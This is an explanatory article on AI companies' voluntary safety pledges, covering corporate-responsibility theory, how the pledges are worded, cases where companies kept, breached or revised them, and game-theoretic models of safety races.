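# Social responsibility pledges by AI companies, and how they hold up under business and government pressure

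## What AI companies promise, and where the idea of corporate responsibility comes from

Since about 2018, AI companies have made public promises about how they will develop their technology and who may use it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish what they find, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, and to keep the technology out of certain weapons. A pledge is a company's public promise to do, or not do, something the law did not require at the time. Legislators have since turned parts of some pledges into law, and companies have written others into contracts, but most still depend on companies choosing to keep them.

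These promises use several technical terms. Training gives a model its abilities. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, often over months and on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text well or succeeds at set tasks. Developers do not choose these abilities one by one, and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Deployment means making a model available for use, either to the public or inside the company, so a company may deploy a model that outsiders have never seen. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra protections under a company's own rules. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon.

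### Duties beyond law and contract

Business scholars use the term corporate social responsibility for duties that a company accepts beyond those required by law and contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry adds that the conduct must aim to benefit someone other than the company, and gives the drug maker Merck as an example. Merck developed a treatment for river blindness knowing that the people who needed it could not pay, and kept giving it away.

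The modern discussion starts with the American economist Howard Bowen, who wrote *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* in 1953 for a council of Protestant and Orthodox churches. He held that businessmen should follow policies "desirable in terms of the objectives and values of our society" (quoted in Caulkins, 2013, *President Howard Bowen & Corporate Social Responsibility*). Bowen was thinking of the economy as a whole. He hoped that responsible managers might offer a "third way" between an unregulated market and socialism (Gond and Badih, 2025, *Making Better Uses of Classics*).

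The management scholar Archie Carroll later split the idea into four layers, usually drawn as a pyramid. *Carroll's pyramid of CSR* (Carroll, 2016) puts profit at the base, followed by obeying the law, ethical conduct that the law doesn't require, and charity at the top. Society requires the first two, expects ethical conduct and desires charity. Most AI pledges belong in the ethical layer. Carroll calls law "codified ethics" and suggests that ethical conduct may anticipate laws not yet written. Supporters of AI pledges see the pledges in roughly the same way.

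### Friedman's objection

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known attack on the idea of corporate responsibility in *A Friedman doctrine*, a newspaper essay that still frames the debate.

1. Only people can have responsibilities, so any talk of what "business" owes society must come down to what particular executives owe.
2. An executive works for the company's owners and owes them the conduct they want. Usually they want as much money as possible, within the law and ethical custom.
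3. If an executive's "social responsibility" means anything, it means acting against the owners' interests, for example by cutting pollution further than either the law or the company's own advantage calls for.
4. Other people pay for this: shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it.
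5. Taxing and spending are the work of governments, under constitutional checks. Nobody elected the executive to do either.

Friedman also argued that skill at running a company does not teach anyone how to cure inflation, and that an executive who tries to do so at the company's expense may lose the job, customers or staff. He rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. In his view, people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and are looking for an undemocratic way around it. This is a difficult objection for defenders of voluntary AI safety rules, who often argue that the technology moves faster than legislatures do.

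One reply to Friedman concerns harm to outsiders. His position works best if a company can earn the money first and let its owners do good with it afterwards. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this for corporate charity but not where the same act produces both the profit and the damage. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings, and a shareholder who cares about the killings may do more good by stopping the sales than by donating the dividends to gun control.

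In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean action when λ × *d* is larger than the profit forgone. As an invented AI example, suppose that releasing a model before its safeguards are ready would earn an extra $100 million and do $150 million of harm. Shareholders would vote to wait only if their λ were above two-thirds. Early release would be a net loss for society because the harm exceeds the gain. It is hard to see how shareholders could use their dividends to undo the release of a dangerous model.

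Another reply is that responsibility serves a company's long-run interests, because responsible companies attract better staff, keep their customers and stay out of trouble. Friedman fully agreed, but he considered such spending ordinary business and thought calling it social responsibility was window dressing. The evidence that responsibility is profitable is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a slight positive correlation between companies' social and financial performance, and it is unclear which causes which. Friedman's concession matters more than this correlation for AI pledges, because a company that keeps a pledge only for profit should not be expected to keep it once it stops being profitable.

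The owners may also agree to pursue a goal other than profit. Friedman did not object to people setting up a corporation to run a hospital, or to a sole proprietor giving up income for a cause. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy, an idea they returned to in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022). By then shareholders were already pressing companies on social issues, sometimes at a cost to market value.

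Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows the limits of this reply. Its incorporation papers have committed it to a public benefit since 2021, and later versions describe that benefit as developing advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the disclosure document required before a public sale of shares, so new investors can read about the mission before they buy. They will have little power over it afterwards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi, explains that the founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. Buying a share is also a poor sign of consent. In Hart and Zingales's model, people who had no part in choosing a company's dirty action will still pay full price for its shares, so a purchase is little evidence of how the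 buyer would have voted.

None of these replies fully answers the democratic worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher George Brenkert accepts that companies do good this way but thinks it is a mistake to encourage the practice, because citizens then hand over decisions they ought to make together. How much AI risk to accept seems to be such a decision. Friedman's doctrine doesn't excuse companies that break their word, though, because he held that they must pursue profit without deception or fraud.

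### Six forms of pledge

AI companies' pledges take six main forms. In practice, these differ in who receives the promise, which largely determines who can complain if the company breaks it.

AI companies address their statements of principle to everyone, which gives no particular person a way to hold a company to them. Anthropic says publicly that it develops advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and calls this its "Company Purpose". *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 42 uses of that phrase in the company's 318-page prospectus. In the same document, Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve this purpose.

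Pledges to avoid certain uses of AI are narrower and easier to check. Google's 2018 principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons, are the standard example. Google made that promise to the public and to its employees, and the employees were better placed to notice a breach.

Governments broker a third kind of pledge, usually around a summit, which companies make to the host and the other signatories. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, ten companies and six countries agreed to some independent testing of models, early warnings, and shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not yet clear how the signatories would enforce the agreement.

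A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first prominent one. These frameworks are meant for the public, including regulators, but each company writes and applies its own rules and can change them.

AI companies make promises about their resources or structure mainly to the people who fund, join or found them. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with the right to elect directors who will make up most of the board. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

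Finally, contract terms bind a named customer. Anthropic excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its agreements with the Pentagon. In a case like this, the customer promises to limit how it uses the model, and the company promises the public that it will insist on those limits. Only the parties can enforce the contract, and outsiders often cannot read it.

### Why companies make them

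Bowen asked the same question about the businessmen of 1953. As Gond and Badih quote him, he gave three answers: others had forced businessmen to care, others had persuaded them to, and the separation of ownership from control in large corporations had given managers room to act on that concern. Bowen also noticed that many saw social responsibility as a way to sell capitalism to the public. AI companies have similarly mixed motives.

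Conviction is the motive the companies prefer to talk about, and in some cases there is reason to believe them. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and say they left to build a company that put safety first. In 2023, Vox reported in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* that they were giving up control of the board to outside experts with only a limited financial stake in the company's success. Giving up control is better evidence of conviction than a mission statement, though the voting power the founders kept in 2026 makes the sacrifice smaller.

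Recruitment also gives AI companies a reason to make safety pledges. AI researchers are scarce, and some care a great deal about safety. By making a pledge, a company tells these researchers that their work will count, and breaking it gives them a reason to leave. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team charged with keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024, partly because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, a Boston 25 News article on Anthropic's prospectus, lists the loss of key staff among the company's ordinary business risks.

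Appealing to customers is another plausible motive for these pledges, but there is less evidence for it. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents and damage its reputation. A business that gives a model access to its code or records has reason to want a careful supplier, but it is unclear how many customers pay attention to the wording of a safety framework.

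Regulation gives companies another reason to make pledges. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. Each company therefore has a stake in how its rivals behave, and a joint pledge is an easy way to influence them. It may also persuade legislators that they can wait. Friedman expected the opposite, that executives who talked about their social duties would end up inviting the "iron fist of Government bureaucrats". When 16 companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a way to tell the motives apart. Chadwick (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quotes him as saying that companies sincere about their promises should support writing them into law. This test is useful but imperfect,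 because a company can believe in its own rules and still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

### The main pledges, 2018 to 2026

Governments have asked AI companies for different things at different summits. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds and to pause if they could not reduce the risks. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 mostly covered other subjects. Leading AI companies endorsed two voluntary commitments there, according to Fortune (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes the first as a commitment to generate evidence for policymakers about how people use AI. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes the second as concerning tests of AI across languages and cultures. TIME found no overt mention in the commitments of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate on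 AI risks, and an American official in Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright. The Paris Call returned to testing and warnings nine months later, but without the United States, China, Google or Meta.

| Date | Who made the pledge | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | A charter committing it to AI that benefits all of humanity |
| June 2018 | Google | Principles that ruled out AI for weapons |
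| 2021 | Anthropic | A public benefit written into its incorporation papers |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | A fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, for research on controlling superintelligent AI |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, to the White House | Safety testing before release, among other measures |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Policy, with thresholds and a pause commitment |
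| May 2024 | 16 companies, in Seoul | Published thresholds, and a pause if they could not reduce the risks |
| February 2026 | Leading US, Canadian and Indian companies, in New Delhi | Evidence on how people use AI, and tests across languages and cultures |
| November 2026 | Ten companies, in the Paris Call | Some independent testing, early warnings, and shutdown when systems go wrong |

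## How a pledge is worded, and when it counts as broken

Outsiders can tell whether a company has broken a promise to run a named test before every release and publish the result, but not whether it has broken a promise to give testing appropriate attention. Most AI pledges fall somewhere in between. To place one, it helps to ask what triggers the duty, what the company must then do, by what standard and by what date, who judges whether the company has done it, and who may change the promise.

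The strength of a pledge also depends on its verbs. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, ranks "must", "will" and "commit to" as strongest, along with flat statements of practice such as "we test every model". "Intend" and "aim" are weaker, "may" and "consider" weaker still, and "recommend" and "encourage" weakest. The words that introduce a list can also matter. If a company promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, Zhu treats the promise as changed, but not if the list began with "for example".

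### The White House, Seoul and G7 texts

| Question | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | For many clauses, a model more powerful than any yet released | Work on "the most advanced" AI systems | Work on a frontier model |
| What act? | Eight commitments, from testing to research | Eleven recommended actions | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds, and stop if risks stay above them |
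| By what standard? | Rarely stated | "Appropriate" measures | Thresholds that each company sets |
| By what date? | At once, until regulation replaces them | None | Framework due by the next summit, in February 2025 |
| Who judges? | Nobody named | Nobody yet | The company, mostly |
| Who may change it? | Not stated | The G7 governments | Each company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons |

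The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments that seven companies made that July. Many of them apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Those commitments therefore did not cover a company's new model if it was slightly weaker than its best rival's. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The commitments could then apply to companies behind the frontier too.

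Some of the eight commitments are fairly easy to check. The companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new public release within scope, covering safety tests, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They could leave out tests for dangerous abilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible, but outsiders can still see whether a company published the report. They can also see whether it kept its promises to offer prizes or bounties to outsiders who find flaws and to provide tools that identify images or audio made with its own system.

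Other clauses are very hard for an outsider to check. Companies would "invest in" security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but any spending at all would satisfy that wording. The detail under that heading is much firmer, since it limits access to staff whose jobs require it, but only people inside the company can see whether this happens. Companies would also "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove a breach of the commitment on trust and safety teams.

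Wang and colleagues found that the pledge's text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored 16 companies on each indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with about half if they had answered at random. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. "Protecting children" was among the hardest cases. Meta earned the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

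*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits the signatories to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, so outsiders can check whether each company published one on time. The companies also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government told the press that companies would hold back models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This summary leaves out that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses its own models against them. A company that set its thresholds high enough could release a very dangerous model without breaking the pledge.

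The Seoul text ends with its most useful sentence for outsiders, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but does not specify who should be able to do so. Companies may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and each company decides for itself whether this exception applies.

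The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is closer to advice than to a promise. Most of its clauses tell organisations what they "should" do or "are encouraged" to do. Where it does use "commit", the wording is soft, and organisations commit only to devote attention to listed risks "as appropriate". The governments left monitoring for later. Companies can endorse the code without saying which parts they accept, as Inflection AI did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement that it would "support" the code.

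The wording of pledges has not become tighter over time. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, says the document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and names no auditors, deadlines or consequences.

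### Tightening one promise

Suppose a company promises not to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. The company decides what is unacceptable, and releasing a model implies that it judged the risk acceptable, so nobody could show that it broke the promise. Six changes, one for each question, would let an outsider show this, but each has a drawback for the company.

1. *Name the danger that triggers the rule.* "Unacceptable risk" becomes "real help to untrained people in making a biological weapon". The company can no longer weigh this danger against the model's benefits. The public loses something as well, because the promise no longer covers cyberattacks or anything else.
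2. *Set a standard.* "Real help" means that novices using the model complete a fixed list of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. The company gives up the right to explain away an awkward result, and has to live with the test even if it turns out to be a poor one.
3. *Define the act.* "Release" covers selling the model, giving it away and using it inside the company, and "model" includes modified versions of older ones. The company loses the use of its best model while testing continues, and must pay to test minor updates.
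4. *Fix a date.* The result comes out at least 14 days before release. The company gives up some speed and any chance of surprising its rivals.
5. *Hand over the verdict.* A named outside evaluator runs the test and publishes without needing the company's approval. The company must let outsiders work with an unreleased model and loses control over what they report.
6. *Limit changes.* A new version of the rule takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it with reasons, and never applies to a model that the company has already trained. The company can no longer repair a bad rule quickly or relax it when a rival launches first.

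The promise now reads:

> We will not sell, give away or use internally any model, including a modified version of an older one, if novices using it complete the listed laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. The named evaluator will run this test and publish the result, without needing our approval, at least 14 days before release. Changes to this rule take effect 90 days after we publish them with our reasons, and do not apply to models we have already trained.

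An outsider could check most of this pledge against the evaluator's report and the relevant dates to see whether the company had broken it. Use inside the company would still be hard to see.

Some companies have loosened the wording of their pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The newer version kept "substantially accelerating" but compared it only with "historical rates". DeepMind also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". Zhu found that OpenAI added a footnote under which modified versions of a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safeguards. None of the twelve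 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined committed a company not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

There is a reasonable case for vague wording. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure whether a model helps people make weapons, and a company that publicly commits to the wrong number may end up testing for the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. But companies need no new science to set a date, define "release" or give notice of changes.

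### Kept, breached, revised, lapsed or reinterpreted

A company has **kept** a pledge if its conduct matched the wording when the pledge required it to act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of a series of numbered standards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections, but its rules required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic therefore kept its pledge when doing so was inconvenient, although it judged its own tests.

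A **breach** is conduct that contradicts a pledge still in force. Clear examples are the companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories after the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. By December, only Nvidia had left the list, having published its framework late.

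Companies can also reinterpret a pledge without changing its wording. IBM responded to the Seoul commitments by summarising its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists both separately from the companies that published nothing, but does not count IBM's summary as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. The two companies it adds to those that published nothing appear to be IBM and Samsung. The stricter count fits the wording better, since the signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

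A pledge has **lapsed** when it fades without anyone keeping, breaking or withdrawing it. Inflection signed the White House commitments in 2023, and its founder, Mustafa Suleyman, then left for Microsoft. When MIT Technology Review asked the signatories what they had done, for its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Inflection declined to comment. That is weak evidence of a lapse, since a company may keep a promise without talking about it. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were not withdrawn when a later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

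Finally, a company may **revise** a pledge by changing its text, and companies often do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, though companies also added 173 new ones. Where companies published accounts of their changes, those accounts omitted 30% of the changes and, for another 34%, named the general area without explaining what had changed. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

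These percentages depend on fine judgements. Language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, no human other than Zhu coded independently, and the coders often disagreed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment held when the coder changed. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that people who write change logs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures than the old ones.

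It can be hard to tell whether a company has revised a pledge or broken it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". When the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of abandoning that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy lacked them.

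On the definition used here, this was a revision, because Anthropic had replaced the promise seven months before the release. It had also followed its own procedure, in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the promise was meant to bind Anthropic at the time of the release, and such a promise constrains a company little if the company may rewrite it beforehand. Anthropic also announced the change poorly, showing it in a marked-up copy of the policy but not flagging it in the main version history. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi makes the general point about a larger revision in February 2026. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but holds that it still broke promises other people had relied on.

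A company can also break one pledge by revising another. The Seoul signatories agreed that if their approaches changed, they would explain why in public updates. xAI signed, but Zhu found that it then issued four new versions of its framework without explaining the changes. Stelling and colleagues show that one of these versions replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Under the plain wording of the Seoul text, xAI could change its framework but had to give reasons.

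### Was pressure the cause?

Companies weaken pledges because rivals are gaining on them, because a government is pressuring them, or because they have learned that a rule was badly designed. The timing of the change, the company's stated reasons, insiders' accounts, and the actions of comparable companies help to distinguish these causes, but none is enough alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* noted that Trump officials were reportedly threatening the company's $200 million Pentagon contract at the time, over its refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing suggests government pressure, but timing is the weakest of the four tests, because a company that revises its policy four times in four months will usually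 have a revision close to any given event.

Anthropic cited competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". A stated reason deserves more weight when it embarrasses the company. Citing competition was slightly embarrassing, but less so than saying it had given in to the Pentagon would have been.

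Insiders gave a more mixed account. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to Zvi, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start, which presents the change as a lesson learned. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he was not defending a promise of his own, though he did have the new policy to defend.

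Comparing similar companies is the best way to check the cause, because they face the same market but not always pressure from the same official. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute's evaluators had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening earlier commitments. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but Zhu's count shows the same overall trend. Competition is therefore the most likely main cause, along with some sincere changes of mind. The only evidence that the Pentagon was the cause is the timing.

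### Limits of the written record

The wording of a pledge shows outsiders what a company has promised, but much less about what the company does. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. Wang and colleagues add that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence, so a company could have fulfilled the others without telling the public.

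The text of a pledge cannot show whether it changed anything, and a company can keep a promise to do what it already does without giving anything up. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the White House signatories' replies for MIT Technology Review, found it unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway. AI Central likewise argues that every signatory of the September 2026 document already had the controls it describes.

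A precisely worded pledge can also rely on a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. The tightened promise about biological weapons has this weakness. A model could pass the tests on the listed laboratory tasks, and the company could keep its pledge, even if the model gave real help with a step that nobody had thought to list.

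## What economic models and older industries lead us to expect

Clear wording lets outsiders see when a company has broken a pledge, but it does not make the pledge worth keeping for the company. Economists study when promises are worth keeping using game theory, which predicts what people will do when each person's outcome depends on what the others choose.

### A promise between two companies

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, and each can keep the promise or drop it. The invented scores below measure how well each company does, counting its profits and its interest in avoiding an AI disaster. Company A's score comes first.

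| | B keeps its promise | B drops its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each made a promise. If B keeps its promise, A scores 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its promise, A scores 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. A does one point better by dropping its promise whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore drop their promises and score 2, although both would score 3 if they kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is greedy or insincere, and exchanging promises doesn't help because the scores stay the same.

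Suppose a company that breaks its promise faces a penalty *p*. Breaking the promise then earns it 4 − *p* if its rival keeps its own promise and 2 − *p* if the rival doesn't, while keeping the promise earns 3 or 1. In both cases, keeping the promise is better when *p* is above 1, the amount a company gains by breaking it. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of staff, customers or insurance cover, and a reward of more than 1 for keeping the promise would have the same effect. But a penalty only works if somebody notices the breach. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2. Vague wording makes breaches harder to detect, so it weakens a pledge even when the penalty is large. The penalty also has to grow with the market, because the gain from breaking the promise does.

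Companies that compete year after year can punish each other for broken promises without outside help. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. A company that breaks its promise first gains one point that year and loses one in every later year, compared with keeping it. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the company cares about next year at least half as much as this year. The threat of punishment stops working if the company expects to win the whole market this year and have no rivals afterwards.

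A third company that never made a promise faces no penalty for breaking one, so it races ahead. How the other two fare depends on where the danger comes from. In the table, each company starts with 2, loses 1 for its own restraint and gains 2 from each rival's. If that rule still holds with three companies, the two that keep their promises get 3 each and the outsider gets 6. The two still do better than the 2 each would get if everyone raced.

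But restraint may help only if every company shows it, because one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster. In that case, the two companies each give up 1 without any benefit and end up with 1. A heavy penalty would hold them to promises they would have been better off not making. Companies that expect this will refuse to sign or ask for a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its protections if rivals proceed without similar ones. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

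*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which two companies can agree before each interaction to act safely. The agreement binds them only if both accept it, so neither has to hold back alone. If a company agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does this also loses some speed. Companies that refuse to agree can race without punishment. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of this line of research, the arrangement led, under all the conditions in the model, to high levels of the behaviour that was best for everyone. The model allows only fully safe or fully unsafe conduct, and its companies accept punishment in advance, which AI companies have rarely done.

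In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### A race with one winner

The two-company game shows that companies will drop their promises, but not how much safety they will give up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates this for a race with a single winner. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

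Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

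1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so the difference is *s* × *e*. The team therefore gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team therefore loses ε/*n*.
3. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*).

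The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability, and the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
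| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity, and in this table it also rises with the number of teams. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, but most cut safety anyway, so a company's sincere concern about AI risk does not guarantee that it will hold back.

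In the model, when every team knows every team's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as rivals catch up. This is a problem for pledges to publish test results, because rivals can often learn how capable an AI system is from a report on how dangerous it is.

The percentages are not forecasts. In practice, several AI companies sell similar products, and second place is worth a lot of money. The economic model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, and it leaves out customers, regulators and promises. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams could escape the race through agreements with each other, mergers, shared technology and greater trust.

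### Investors, and the race to the top

Both models treat a company as a single decision-maker. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that a frontier AI company has little freedom because it depends on investors and suppliers of computing power. These backers spend billions and will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that insisted on them would lose its funding and then its place at the frontier, so even a company founded for safety reasons has to act like one that maximises profit. They concluded that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

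In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher quotes that line as a prediction that came true when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It did, but this is only weak evidence about investors, because Anthropic blamed its competitors and the two-company game predicts the same result without investors. Shareholders also cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, although they can refuse to invest more. Hermle and Leicht accept that safe AI is often the better product, and backers have no reason to object to safety work that improves sales.

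Anthropic has long argued the opposite, describing a "race to the top". In its account, when one company adopts a safety policy, staff, customers and regulators ask its rivals why they have not done the same, and the rivals follow. In the game, this means a good reputation is worth more than the one point a company gains by dropping its promise.

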